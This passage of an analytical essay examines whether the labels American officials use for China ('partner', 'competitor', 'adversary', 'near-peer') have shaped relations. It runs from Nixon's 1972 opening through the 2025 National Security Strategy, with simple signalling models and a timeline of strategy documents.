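| Japan | Opposition to a revival of "Japanese militarism" | The highest value on friendly relations |
| Taiwan | A province of China, from which all American forces must leave | No challenge to the view that Taiwan is part of China; withdrawal as an ultimate objective; an interest in a peaceful settlement |

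The two sides acknowledged "essential differences" in their social systems and foreign policies, but agreed that neither should seek hegemony, or dominance, in the Asia-Pacific region and that both would oppose any other country that tried. They did not name the Soviet Union. They also agreed to expand trade and exchanges and to stay in contact, including through visits to Beijing by a senior American representative. Three of the four parts of cooperation had therefore begun while China was still publicly supporting the side that American troops were fighting in Vietnam.

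The opening also has parallels in other rivalries. Michael Mazarr's *Imagining the endgame of the US-China rivalry*, in Engelsberg Ideas, cites a RAND study that found seven ways in which great-power rivalries had eased. In one, a rival turned to face a different threat, as Britain and France did when Germany rose.

### What words could still change

Goh objects that the usual account explains why the United States and China reconciled but not when or how. Moscow and Beijing had split publicly by 1962, so the United States and China shared an interest for years before either acted on it. American officials were already debating reconciliation in the 1960s. She argues that they had to stop seeing China as an irrational enemy, worse than the Soviet Union, before a bargain could look reasonable.

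Kissinger's remarks in Mao's study give Goh's argument some support. He told Mao that the Americans had thought all communist states were "the same phenomenon" and had not understood the differences until Nixon took office. If so, calling them all "communist" had kept the Americans from seeing a quarrel between China and the Soviet Union that they could use. But Kissinger was flattering both Mao and Nixon, and Nixon told Zhou that he had seen the communist world as a single bloc only before 1959. The interests view can also explain the timing fairly well. The quarrel over doctrine and consulates became a danger of invasion only in 1968 and 1969, and the American approach and the Chinese response both came soon afterwards. Goh's argument explains the American delay better than the Chinese one.

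Words had a clearer effect on what the leaders could defend at home. Nixon told Zhou that the problem with Taiwan was "what we are going to say about it", not what the United States would do. He feared that the far right, the pro-Soviet left and supporters of India would seize on the communiqué's language and force him into a strong pro-Taiwan statement, which would make his policy harder to carry out. In private he went further than the communiqué, as The Diplomat's *What Did Nixon Promise China About Taiwan* (2022) points out. He accepted that Taiwan was part of China and promised not to support its independence. He restricted the transcript to the people at the table and one general, and his secretary of state received an edited version.

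The wording constrained the two leaders, but they wanted the agreement enough to write around it. If the shared threat had been weaker, the constraint might have stopped them.

Political danger at home can also make a soft label a more credible signal. Suppose Borland's president will lose votes for calling Arland a partner. A content government may accept the loss because it expects years of trade and lower military spending, while a predatory one gains only a few months in which Arland lowers its guard. If 24 of the 40 content states and 12 of the 60 predatory ones still call Arland a partner, Arland's estimate that Borland is content rises from 40 to 67 percent. That change is smaller than the one the tanks produced, but it is no longer zero. The signal weakens if the president can privately assure hardliners at home that he doesn't mean it.

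Nixon's anti-communist record gave him some protection from his critics, but he was still taking a political risk in an election year. He worked hard to reduce that risk by keeping the communiqué vague, which also meant that listeners could learn less from it. The visit itself, which Americans watched live on television, was probably the stronger signal. Mao had opponents too. He told Nixon that a "reactionary group" opposed to the contact had fled abroad by air, a reference to the flight in which his chosen successor, Lin Biao, had died five months earlier.

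Hostile statements may be informative even when friendly ones are not. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, modelled a crisis in which a threatened state can build arms, find new allies or strike first, as well as back down or stand firm. In that setting, statements that carry no direct penalty can still change beliefs about intentions. A government that declares its hostility gives the other side a reason to prepare, so it has something to lose by speaking. Fearon himself noted, citing work in economics, that cheap talk can sometimes show a willingness to negotiate seriously. The interests view is therefore better supported in its claim that a mild label cannot create trust than in any assumption that a hostile label is harmless.

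Nixon's private assurances on Taiwan were also weak because hardly anyone in his own government knew of them. He promised that American officials would stop saying Taiwan's status was undetermined, "if I can control our bureaucracy". He resigned in August 1974 without having recognised Beijing, and the two countries did not establish diplomatic relations until January 1979. The dispute over Taiwan could have caused that delay by itself, whatever words the leaders had used in 1972.

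## The view that officials should name a hostile rival plainly

A mild label may mislead the people who use it without reassuring the rival. Several American writers, most of them conservative, think this has happened with China. They say calling China a "competitor" hides what the Chinese Communist Party wants, gives Americans little reason to prepare, and tempts officials to make concessions in exchange for meetings. The Chinese scholar Yan Xuetong also thinks polite words have done damage, although he wants a steadier relationship and the American writers want the United States to win.

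### What "competitor" assumes

Yu objects that "competitor" assumes shared rules. He thinks the word calls up an Olympic race whose losers accept the result. His evidence that China does not accept the rules is mostly about access. People in China cannot freely use Google, Wikipedia or YouTube, while Americans can still debate whether to ban one Chinese app, TikTok. The Chinese state subsidises strategic industries and protects its home market, and in 2024 the United States had a $295.4 billion deficit in goods trade with China.

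This evidence shows that the contest is lopsided, but it is weaker evidence of China's aims. A government might block Wikipedia only because it fears its own citizens, and Japan ran large trade surpluses with the United States in the 1980s while it was an ally. More practically, Yu argues that the word affects which remedies people think of. A country facing a competitor tries to innovate more, whereas one facing an adversary also secures its supply chains and protects its research. He gives no example of an agency that changed its plans because of the word.

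James Fanell, a retired navy captain and former intelligence director for the US Pacific Fleet, wrote the "Stay the Course" letter in July 2019 in reply to "China is not an enemy". His letter had 130 signatories, according to Washington Free Beacon's *Open Letter to President Trump Urges Him to Stay the Course* (2019). "Stay the Course", as printed in the Taipei Times (2019), argues that forty years of engagement with China had helped erode American security. It says that many American experts had misjudged Beijing's intentions or blamed its conduct on the difficulty of governing 1.3 billion people, and had told policymakers that a richer China would become a "responsible stakeholder".

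On this account, the mistaken belief came before the friendly vocabulary, so a harsher word would not have corrected the experts. The letter is more persuasive when it warns that Beijing planned to wait out Trump's presidency and urges him to build his policies into institutions before he left. A label in a strategy document does little to achieve that, because the next president can publish a new strategy.

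### Pottinger and Gallagher on victory

Matt Pottinger was deputy national security adviser from 2019 to 2021, and Mike Gallagher, a Republican, chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In *No Substitute for Victory*, Pottinger and Gallagher (2024) objected to the Biden administration's phrase "managing competition" because it describes a method but not a goal. Their goal is a China "free from communist dictatorship", though they say they do not mean forcible regime change. They want faster rearmament, less Chinese access to Western technology and franker speech. They argue that "lukewarm statements" denying there is a cold war make a hot war more likely, because Americans relax and Chinese leaders expect Washington to give way.

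Their most persuasive point is that people outside government depend more on how officials describe a rival in public. A Pentagon planner can read secret assessments of China, but a company deciding whether to open a sensitive research centre there cannot, and neither can someone deciding whether to download TikTok. If officials describe the contest as narrow, both may conclude that it doesn't concern them.

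Supporters of plain naming draw their evidence that soft language leads a government to make concessions mainly from 2023. They say that the White House had planned to let a Chinese spy balloon cross the country without telling the public, and that it played down reports of a Chinese listening post in Cuba. It then sent five cabinet-level officials to China between May and August. In return, Beijing promised to resume suspended military talks, began a dialogue on artificial intelligence and offered tentative help in curbing the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

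Rush Doshi, who had worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council, replied in *What Does America Want From China*, by Doshi, Weiss and colleagues. He said the administration had immediately limited what the balloon could observe and had worked against Chinese bases abroad since its first weeks. Pottinger and Gallagher mostly count visits, silences and weak responses as concessions, and they do not name an export control that Biden gave up to get a meeting. Doshi added that Trump had compromised over Hong Kong, Xinjiang and technology policy in exchange for Chinese purchases from states that mattered to his re-election. Doshi was defending an administration he had served in, but Trump's January 2020 trade deal, made despite tough language, did include large purchases of farm goods and energy.

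### Yan Xuetong on false friends

Yan was director of Tsinghua University's Institute of International Studies in Beijing when he published *The Instability of China-US Relations* in 2010. The paper begins with recent events. In November 2009 Barack Obama and the Chinese president, Hu Jintao, issued a warm joint statement, but within a month their governments were quarrelling, first over American trade sanctions on steel tubes and later over internet freedom, arms sales to Taiwan and Obama's meeting with the Dalai Lama. On 2 April 2010 the presidents spoke by telephone for an hour, and relations quickly recovered. Yan argued that such sudden swings had been normal since the 1990s and attributed them to "superficial friendship", the policy of pretending to be friends.

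The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston read this as a theory of failed expectations, in which leaders overestimate how cooperative the relationship is and so react more strongly to bad news. Suppose Arland expects Borland to side with it in eight disputes out of ten, and Borland does so in four. Arland feels betrayed. If it had expected five, it would hardly have noticed the difference. Johnston thought the theory fitted the Obama years well, noting that by January 2010 some Chinese scholars were reporting that people now called Obama a "false gentleman". But he also questioned Yan's theory and evidence, and asked whether something else could explain the swings.

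In *What ails Sino-US relations*, an interview with the state newspaper China Daily, Yan (2010) said that China and the United States had fewer common interests than conflicting ones, and that neither was willing to face this. In *Let's Not Be Friends*, Yan (2013) wanted each side to define the other clearly as a political competitor, and thought an "unfriendly, but stable" relationship would be healthier than a false friendship. He distinguished positive cooperation, in which both sides want the same thing, from preventive cooperation, in which they want different things but agree to keep the conflict from getting worse. Examples of preventive cooperation include preventing collisions in the South China Sea and the two countries' agreement in the late 1990s to stop targeting nuclear weapons at each other.

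| Question | Yu, Fanell, Pottinger and Gallagher | Yan |
|---|---|---|
| Why do the two states clash? | The Communist Party's nature and ambitions | A rising power and a dominant one both want first place |
| What does plain speech achieve? | It rouses Americans and shows Beijing that they will resist | It lowers expectations, so disputes cause less shock |
| What can they agree on? | Little, until Beijing is weaker or has different leaders | Limits on their conflicts, even without trust |
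| How should it end? | Beijing stops trying to prevail | It continues as peaceful competition |

Yan treats "competitor" as the honest word, but Yu considers it a euphemism. When Yan was writing, "competitor" was more candid than the official word, "partner".

Some Chinese commentators preferred the pretence of friendship. The nationalist newspaper Huanqiu, known in English as the Global Times, argued in *China & U.S.: Better to Be False Friends than Real Enemies* (2011) that China was the weaker side and gained by drawing the United States towards friendship. Yan had some sympathy for this view. *How to Avoid a U.S.-China Cold War* (Yan and Qi, 2012) argued that the two states would not slide into a cold war while they kept up the superficial friendship. If so, the pretence makes relations more volatile but also limits how far they deteriorate.

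Washington later followed half of Yan's advice. In *Competitors that are neither friends nor foes*, Yan (2019) observed that Washington had called Beijing a strategic competitor but Beijing had not returned the label. Relations did not become steadier. The two governments fought a trade war, each closed one of the other's consulates in 2020, and Beijing suspended military talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. This counts only weakly against Yan's prediction, because he had asked both sides to adopt the word and Washington raised tariffs soon after adopting it.

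### Whether talks with an adversary are useless

Yu writes that one can negotiate with a competitor over tariffs, but cannot outcompete a system that sees American politics as "a contagion and a mortal threat". Pottinger and Gallagher want "intensive diplomacy" from a position of strength. They say Reagan's dealings with Moscow were perhaps more productive than any predecessor's, but that this became possible only after he had rebuilt American power and Mikhail Gorbachev had come to office. They don't think Americans can solve problems with Xi, and want Washington to hold out for a different kind of leader. Waiting could postpone any serious agreement for as long as Xi rules.

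If a rival is likely to cheat, some agreements are a bad idea, but others may still be worthwhile. Suppose Arland thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Borland will break a limit on missiles. The agreement is worth 6 units to Arland if Borland keeps it, and costs Arland 10 if it discovers the cheating too late. The expected value is

0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 10 = −5.2

so Arland should refuse. Now suppose that inspectors would catch the cheating early enough to hold the loss to 2 units. The value becomes

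0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 2 = 0.4

and Arland should sign, although it trusts Borland no more than before. Reagan followed similar reasoning when he insisted on inspections in the 1987 missile treaty.

Hostility therefore matters most where cheating is hard to see, as with a promise not to steal secrets by hacking. It matters much less for an emergency telephone line, because the other side notices at once if a general doesn't answer. In their reply to critics, Pottinger and Gallagher quoted Doshi's own book, where he writes that China has "repeatedly reneged on its various tactical concessions". That is a good reason to demand inspections and avoid making concessions in advance, but not to refuse the telephone line.

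The declared aim may be a bigger obstacle to cooperation than the label. Doshi argued that Beijing would have little reason to exercise restraint if it concluded that Washington sought total victory. An official can call China an adversary without seeking the end of Communist rule, and many writers use "adversary" and "competition" together. Mitchell's *A Grand Strategy of Consolidation* (2026) describes a "sustained competition" with "the most powerful adversary in U.S. history". Pottinger and Gallagher, whose essay is about winning a competition, call China "America's primary adversary" in The Washington Post's *The high cost of failing to contain China* (2024).

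### Whether a soft label weakens defence

Pottinger and Gallagher's main historical example is détente, when, they write, Washington "slashed defense spending" while Moscow armed. Spending did fall in the early 1970s, but the decline began in 1969, as American troops started to leave Vietnam, and détente took shape only at the Moscow summit of 1972. Jimmy Carter was raising the defence budget before Reagan took office, and Reagan's own build-up was well under way when he called the Soviet Union "the focus of evil in the modern world" in 1983.

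They also complained that Biden was cutting defence spending after inflation. It was about 3 percent of GDP, and they wanted 4 or even 5 percent. His latest budget request would have retired ten ships and 250 aircraft and ordered one Virginia-class submarine instead of two. The table compares American defence budgets and controls on technology around three changes of wording.

| Change of wording | Defence money | Controls on technology |
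|---|---|---|
| December 2017: Trump's strategy gives up on engagement and stresses competition | In March Trump had asked for $54 billion more; Congress authorised almost $700 billion six days before the strategy appeared | Restrictions on sales to the telecoms firm Huawei came in May 2019 |
| October 2022: Biden's strategy speaks of "out-competing China" | Congress added about $45 billion to his request for 2023; a debt-limit deal then held growth for 2025 to about 1 percent | Sweeping controls on advanced chips came five days before the strategy |
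| December 2025: Trump's new strategy leaves out "strategic competitor" | In January 2026 Trump called for $1.5 trillion for 2027, up from about $1 trillion | Washington had let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip that summer; Trump approved sales of the stronger H200 four days after the strategy |

These cases do not support the claim that a soft label shrinks defence budgets. More money was already coming before the wording hardened in 2017, and Trump asked for far more just after it softened. The limits on defence spending that Pottinger and Gallagher complained about came while "competition" was still the official word, and resulted in large part from Biden's debt-limit deal with House Republicans.

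Washington relaxed some export controls around the time it softened its language, which fits the complacency argument a little better. But the relaxation began months earlier, during trade talks, so the wish for a deal probably explains both changes. The Biden administration tightened controls while its officials spoke of managing competition. Pottinger and Gallagher themselves call the October 2022 chip rules a particularly important step. Doshi lists what followed during the diplomacy of 2023 and 2024: stricter chip rules, the first screening of American investment in China, a ban on transfers of personal data, and a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it. But budgets and regulations do not measure how careful companies and citizens are, so this part of the complacency argument remains untested.

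Some of the unease is about the purpose of competing with China. In *Insights on US National Security Strategy*, written for the Wilson Center, Lee approves of much of the 2025 strategy's language on trade, Taiwan and supply chains but finds no "rallying cry" that explains why the United States must compete. Lee asks whether Washington would accept Beijing's wider ambitions if trade were mutually beneficial and no invasion of Taiwan were imminent, a question that calling China an adversary would not answer.

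### The reply from those who prefer "competitor"

Doshi's first argument for milder language is that excessive confrontation isolates the United States from its allies. He thinks Beijing knows this and therefore tries to blame Washington for tensions. While describing their policy as competition, Biden's officials agreed a defence pact with Australia and Britain and won wider military access in Australia, Japan, Papua New Guinea and the Philippines. Pottinger and Gallagher also praise Biden's work with allies. But these countries have their own reasons to fear China, and might well have signed the agreements whatever language Washington used.

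His second argument is that a rival needs a reason to hold back. He recommends "tactical reassurance", in which officials explain in person what Washington is and is not doing about Taiwan or technology, so that a suspicious government doesn't decide the worst is inevitable. Jessica Chen Weiss, a China scholar at Cornell, and James Steinberg, a former deputy secretary of state, add that open confrontation would help Chinese leaders rally nationalists at home.

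Pottinger and Gallagher answer that Communist dictatorships become more aggressive as they grow more comfortable, a view they take from Richard Pipes, a historian who served on Reagan's National Security Council. Paul Heer, a former American intelligence analyst, had suggested that stark language from officials like them may have helped to provoke Beijing. Against him they cite Doshi, who writes in his book that Chinese leaders continued to see the United States as a threat to their survival even while American policy was largely welcoming. This evidence is a serious problem for anyone who expects mild language to produce restraint. It is also awkward for Pottinger and Gallagher, because mild language is unlikely to make leaders comfortable if they feel threatened whatever Washington says.

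Supporters of plain naming could reply that Xi sees mild language as weakness and isn't reassured by it. Both they and their critics have to infer how he interprets such language from what China does afterward, and the evidence is mixed. Beijing restored military contacts with Washington in November 2023, but the following April Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, called China the leading supplier of Russia's war machine.

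## How US strategy documents have described China since 2000

Supporters and critics of plain naming both cite what Washington has called China and what happened next. American officials have called China a future partner, a competitor, a rising power they welcomed, and then a competitor again. Each change has a date, so it is possible to check whether relations changed before or after the wording did.

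The table begins in 1997 because a phrase from that year became a point of argument in the 2000 election campaign. For the older strategies, Clayton Dube of the University of Southern California has collected the passages on China from 1987 to 2017.

| Date | Text | Words for China | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1997 | Joint statement by Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin | An aim to build a "constructive strategic partnership" | Jiang came to Washington on a state visit |
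| 1999–2000 | George W. Bush's election campaign | "A competitor, not a strategic partner" | American aircraft had bombed China's embassy in Belgrade |
| September 2002 | National Security Strategy | A welcome for "a strong, peaceful, and prosperous China" | Washington wanted help against al-Qaeda |
| September 2005 and March 2006 | Robert Zoellick's speech, then the National Security Strategy | "Responsible stakeholder" | The two governments had opened a regular senior dialogue |
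| May 2010 | National Security Strategy | A "positive, constructive, and comprehensive relationship" | Relations had recovered from the winter's quarrels |
| February 2015 | National Security Strategy | A welcome for China's "rise" | Barack Obama and Xi Jinping had announced climate targets together |
| December 2017 | National Security Strategy | A "revisionist" power, like Russia | Trump's officials had opened a trade investigation |
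| January 2018 | National Defense Strategy | "Strategic competitor" | The trade investigation was still under way |
| October 2022 | National Security Strategy | "The only competitor" with the intent and, increasingly, the power to reshape the international order | Washington had restricted chip sales five days earlier |
| December 2025 | National Security Strategy | One of two "near-peers" | Trump and Xi had agreed a trade truce in Busan |
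| January 2026 | National Defense Strategy | A power to deter "through strength, not confrontation" | Trump was preparing to visit Beijing |

### From partner to competitor and back, 1997–2015

Clinton and Jiang presented partnership as something to work towards. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington called the bombing a mistake, but Beijing suspended military contacts and talks on human rights. The friendliest label of the period did little to preserve those contacts. In November, however, the two governments reached a deal on China's entry into the World Trade Organization, which both wanted.

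As a presidential candidate, George W. Bush called China a competitor. Condoleezza Rice, his foreign-policy adviser, used "strategic competitor" in Foreign Affairs early in 2000, arguing that China wanted to change the balance of power in Asia in its favour. The phrase was also a convenient way to attack Clinton's record. Bush still urged Congress in May 2000 to give China permanent normal trade relations, as Clinton wanted.

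Relations worsened after Bush took office. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which landed on the island of Hainan, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. By late July China had returned the dismantled plane, and Colin Powell, the secretary of state, had visited Beijing. In Shanghai that October, a month after the attacks of 11 September, Bush told Jiang that he wanted a relationship that was "candid, constructive and cooperative". This episode fits the third-cause pattern, because the attacks gave Washington a reason both to seek Chinese help and to drop an unfriendly label. Relations were already improving, however, so the attacks probably sped up the change.

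According to Chin and colleagues, Philip Zelikow, an academic, wrote the first draft of the 2002 strategy, and Rice, by then national security adviser, edited it herself. She thought earlier strategies had been bureaucratic exercises that nobody took seriously. In the preface, Bush wrote that the great powers were "on the same side" against terrorism. Less than three years after arguing that China was a strategic competitor, Rice was editing a text that welcomed its emergence. American priorities had changed in that time, though China's aims in Asia hardly had. The drafters still hedged, writing that American forces would be strong enough to dissuade any potential adversary from trying to match them.

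In a September 2005 speech, Deputy Secretary of State Zoellick urged China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the international system. He meant that China had grown rich under rules that others maintained and should now help to maintain them. The phrase was both a compliment and a demand, and Chinese officials puzzled over how to translate "stakeholder". Peter Feaver and William Inboden used the phrase in the 2006 strategy, which they drafted. Zoellick had begun regular talks with the Chinese diplomat Dai Bingguo in August 2005, so in this case cooperation began before the label was used.

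Ben Rhodes, Obama's speechwriter and deputy national security adviser, was the main author of the 2010 strategy. The 2015 strategy went further and welcomed "the rise of a stable, peaceful, and prosperous China", in a sentence that China Daily's *US pledges to develop constructive relationship with China* (2015) quoted approvingly. The national security adviser, Susan Rice, introduced the strategy on 6 February and announced the same day that Washington had invited Xi for a state visit (Da, *Stable Relations between China and US*, 2015), so the welcome and the invitation were evidently parts of one policy.

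During that September visit, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. In the weeks before, American officials had told reporters that they were preparing sanctions over such thefts. The threat probably did more to produce the agreement than the friendly sentence in February.

By the end of Obama's presidency, Ash Carter, the defence secretary, and other Pentagon leaders had begun to use a stronger phrase, "great power competition". In September 2016 the Navy Times reported that the National Security Council had ordered them to stop using it about China.

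### How the wording hardened in 2017 and 2018

H. R. McMaster, Trump's national security adviser, hired Nadia Schadlow to write the 2017 strategy. According to Chin and colleagues, she had published an article just before joining the administration that urged Trump to centre the strategy on great-power competition. The main drafters, influenced by outside critics of engagement such as the Princeton professor Aaron Friedberg, thought that a strategy focused on China was overdue. They had therefore formed their view of China before they chose a label for it.

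The White House called China and Russia "revisionist powers", meaning states that want to overturn the existing order, in a summary reproduced in Erickson's *The Trump Administration's New National Security Strategy* (2017). It accused China of stealing intellectual property, coercing its neighbours and militarising the South China Sea. It also said that the United States wanted to continue cooperating with China, but only in a subordinate clause before a list of complaints.

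Trump was less committed to the new vocabulary than his staff were. AJOT's *Trump America First Plan Sees China Russia as U.S. Frenemies* reports that officials told reporters he would call China a "strategic competitor" when he launched the strategy, but he left the phrase out of his speech. He had been Xi's guest in Beijing a month earlier. The speech and the document gave Chinese officials conflicting evidence of how the American government saw China.

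The Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) states that "China is a strategic competitor". It contrasts "long-term strategic competitors" with the "regional adversaries" of earlier strategies, a group that included much weaker states such as Iraq. The Pentagon therefore used "competitor" for the larger military problem, even though "adversary" usually sounds more hostile. The summary also refers to "deterring or defeating" such competitors, language that most people would associate with an enemy. Yet it describes its most far-reaching objective as a military relationship with China based on "transparency and non-aggression".

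Schadlow defended the change in a 2020 Foreign Affairs essay, arguing that American policymakers had clung to illusions after the Cold War, including the belief that trade and membership of international institutions would make China more liberal. She presents the strategy as correcting a mistaken description of China, not as an attempt to change China's behaviour by changing the label.

### Did the 2017 label lead to the tariffs?

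Trump imposed his first tariffs aimed specifically at China on 6 July 2018, on goods worth $34 billion a year, and Beijing retaliated the same day. This was nearly seven months after the strategy, so the timing alone would suggest that the label damaged relations.

Trump had promised the tariffs in his 2016 campaign, however. His trade representative opened the investigation that provided their legal basis in August 2017, four months before the strategy, and reported in March 2018 that China was forcing American companies to hand over technology. Trump also put tariffs on steel from Canada and the European Union in 2018, although nobody in his administration was calling either a strategic competitor. The policy clearly came before the label in this case. The Diplomat's *The Trump Administration's National Security and National Defense Strategies Reveal a Change* (2018), by a visiting scholar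 at Yale, recognised a change of mindset but predicted that policy might not become confrontational, because confrontation would cost too much. The two documents gave little indication of how far Trump would go on trade.

The military relationship better supports the view that labels do harm. China's navy had taken part in RIMPAC, a large American-led exercise in the Pacific, in 2014 and 2016. In May 2018, four months after the defence strategy appeared, the Pentagon withdrew its invitation. It cited the missiles China had placed on disputed islands in the South China Sea, and this new deployment may have been reason enough. But China was already building up the islands in 2016, when the Pentagon kept its invitation in place. The new label, or the thinking behind it, may have made the Pentagon less willing to overlook China's conduct.

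A strategy document might affect cooperation through the instructions that follow it. Chin and colleagues mention a classified 2018 framework for the Indo-Pacific that reportedly guided how officials carried out the strategy in Asia. Trump's last national security adviser declassified it days before leaving office. But the label "strategic competitor" did not rule out agreements, since Trump signed his trade deal with Beijing in January 2020, two years after the Pentagon adopted the term.

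### The 2022 strategy and the chip controls

Biden's officials continued to describe China as a competitor. In interim guidance published in March 2021, they called it the only competitor that might be able to combine economic, diplomatic, military and technological power to mount a sustained challenge. Early drafts of the full strategy circulated in December 2021, and the final text was published on 12 October 2022.

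The White House's *National Security Strategy* (2022) says that Beijing wants to become the world's leading power and calls China the military's "pacing challenge". It also says that the two countries can "coexist peacefully", and offers to work with China on climate change, pandemics, narcotics and, eventually, arms control. Its statement that no country should hold back progress on the climate because of bilateral disputes reads as a rebuke to Beijing, which had suspended climate talks in August after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

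Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the White House was not viewing the world "solely through the prism of strategic competition", according to a report carried by the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ. He meant the message for American allies and neutral states as well as Beijing, because many governments did not want to choose between the United States and China.

The Commerce Department had restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China on 7 October, five days before the strategy came out. Officials had spent months preparing the controls, so the strategy did not cause them, and five days was too short for the controls to have determined its wording. Sullivan had explained the reasoning behind both in a speech on 16 September, saying that in some technologies the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Both documents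 carried out a decision that officials had already made, so the policy came first here too. If the label dates from 2018 or 2021, however, years of talk about competition may have made such controls easier to propose.

Cooperation increased after October 2022, despite the strategy and the chip controls. Biden and Xi met in Bali on 14 November, and their governments agreed to resume climate talks and arranged for Antony Blinken to visit Beijing. Cooperation broke down again in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States and Blinken postponed his trip.

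### What the text studies measure

Chin and colleagues built a dataset of 23 strategy documents from 1977 to 2022, with nearly 16,000 sentences on 899 pages. They counted keywords and the countries each document mentions, and calculated the share of sentences about each region. They also used topic models, which group words that tend to appear together and treat each group as a subject. Kiron Skinner, a co-author, was studying a change she had taken part in, because she had directed policy planning at the State Department in 2018 and 2019 and worked on the new China policy there.

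China appears 58 times in the 2000 strategy, 19 times in 2002, 10 times in 2015, 36 times in 2017 and 60 times in 2022. The study counts "competition" and related words a handful of times in 2015, 42 times in 2017 and 90 times in 2022. Based on these counts, the drafters' interest in competition appears to have grown, most of all under Biden.

The number of times a strategy mentions China is a poor guide to hostility. Clinton's last strategy mentions China almost as often as Biden's does, although Clinton's officials wanted to bring China into the world economy. Counting the word "competition" has the same problem, because Biden's drafters used it both when they promised to outdo China and when they promised to compete responsibly. The 2000 strategy was also much longer than the 2002 one, which accounts for some of the fall in mentions between them.

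New Geopolitics' *Biden and Trump's Competing Visions for China Strategy* compares how often the two most recent strategies mention China, adjusting for length. It counts 64 references in about 13,500 words in 2022 and 25 in about 10,000 words in 2025, a fall from 4.7 to 2.5 per thousand words. But the count leaves out passages that refer to China without naming it. For example, the 2025 drafters warned against letting "any competitor" control the South China Sea, and promised to protect Americans from state subsidies and industrial espionage by "any country or source". Including such passages would make the fall look smaller.

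Asia Society's *Cooperate, Compete, Confront, or Conflict* sorts quotations from five documents of the first Trump and Biden administrations under three headings: confronting or competing with China, cooperating with it, and the risk of conflict. The two administrations agreed almost completely on the threat but differed on cooperation and the risk of conflict. The Biden administration named areas for cooperation and wrote in its defence strategy that conflict was "neither inevitable nor desirable", while Trump's 2018 defence strategy has no comparable assurance.

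Sorting quotations by hand picks up meanings that counting misses, but it depends on the reader's choices. The Asia Society article concludes that Trump's documents largely avoided the idea of cooperation. It does not quote the 2018 document's offer of "an outstretched hand" to competitors and adversaries, provided the United States cooperated from a position of strength. Neither study compares the wording with how the two governments later cooperated, so neither can show whether Biden's gentler phrasing helped.

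### The Busan truce and the softer wording

In April 2025 Trump raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent, and China raised its own to 125 percent. The two governments suspended most of these increases in May. On 9 October China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets in cars, electronics and weapons, and Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a one-year truce. China suspended the October controls and promised to buy soybeans. The United States halved a 20 percent tariff that Trump had linked to fentanyl, and suspended a rule that would have extended export restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted firms.

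The softer National Security Strategy came out five weeks later. It mentions agreements that Trump signed on his October travels, so the drafters were still working on it after the trip. The strategy calls economics "the ultimate stakes" and raises the possibility of a "genuinely mutually advantageous economic relationship with Beijing". It uses "near-peers" in a passage about the two economies that criticizes American policy for continuing to treat China as a poor country. The term acknowledges China's strength but doesn't indicate whether its aims are hostile.

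The changes on Taiwan are mixed. Biden's drafters wrote that the United States would "oppose" unilateral changes to the status quo, whereas Trump's wrote in 2025 that it "does not support" them, which is weaker. But Biden's drafters had also reassured Beijing that Washington did not support Taiwan's independence. Trump's drafters left out this reassurance and, as Gu points out in *China as a "near-peer"*, did not explicitly restate the One China policy. They also made deterring a war over the island a priority, ideally by keeping American forces superior.

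David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested three possible reasons for the milder tone (Yeung and Valerio, 2025, *Trump's security strategy is making a hard pivot on China. Why now?*, CNN). The White House may have wanted to protect the planned summit with Xi. The change may also have come about because Trump's second cabinet had fewer traditional Republican security thinkers than his first, or because the trade war had shown that China could seriously damage the American economy too.

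If Sacks's third reason is right, China's hold over rare earths led to both the truce and the wording, so the episode fits the third-cause pattern. If Trump wanted a deal and his staff wrote the strategy to match, the policy came first. The dates fit both explanations but make it very unlikely that the new strategy brought about the truce. Its milder tone may still have helped keep relations calm until May 2026, when the two governments adopted the phrase "constructive strategic stability".

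Schadlow, who had no part in drafting the 2025 strategy, thinks readers have exaggerated the change. In The Wire China's *Trump 2.0's National Security Strategy* (2025), she said that Trump's approach to China had not changed significantly and that the White House wanted "to preserve room for negotiation". She argued that most of the strategy's aims, such as technological dominance, would require a more hawkish policy because China stood in the way. If she is right, the label changed much less than the tone, and a later official could bring back the old word without changing the policy.

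Schadlow also expected the strategy to give the agencies useful direction. A more sceptical essay published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, argued that the White House had drafted the text with little consultation, so the rest of the administration was less likely to support it, and that a crisis over Taiwan could soon put great-power competition back at the centre of American policy.

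The *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), published by the Pentagon under its new name, the Department of War, also combines a soft tone with military ambition. It promises "respectful relations" and says that a decent peace does not require regime change in Beijing. It also calls China the most powerful state relative to the United States since the 19th century. As Lin and Hart pointed out for CSIS, it does not mention Taiwan by name, but its planned defence along the first island chain would cover the island.

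### How Chinese analysts read the missing label

The Chinese government cautiously welcomed the new tone of the 2025 strategy. Asked about the document, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, spoke of "mutual respect, peaceful coexistence and win-win cooperation" and told Washington to be careful about Taiwan. Sacks considered this response fairly positive by the ministry's standards.

Chinese scholars were more sceptical. Meng Weizhan of Fudan University wrote that the change in wording did not mean that the United States had stopped seeing China as a competitor, and that Trump might be looking for a better position from which to compete. The state-run Global Times quoted an expert who pointed to the strategy's repeated emphasis on eliminating outside competitors.

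According to Brookings, Chinese analysts commonly saw the 2025 strategy as a transitional document and a compromise among security hawks, officials concerned mainly with trade and industry, and "America First" politicians who want to spend less abroad. They thought competition was moving towards technology, supply chains and Latin America. Most saw no reason for China to fundamentally change its approach. The analysts also worried that American policy could harden quickly if Trump's priorities changed or a new crisis broke out.

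This is some of the best evidence for the view that governments discount each other's labels. Most of these analysts recognized that the phrase had been left out deliberately, but still judged American intentions by budgets, legislation and military plans. However, scholars in China write under political constraints, and their published opinions may differ from the advice Xi receives.

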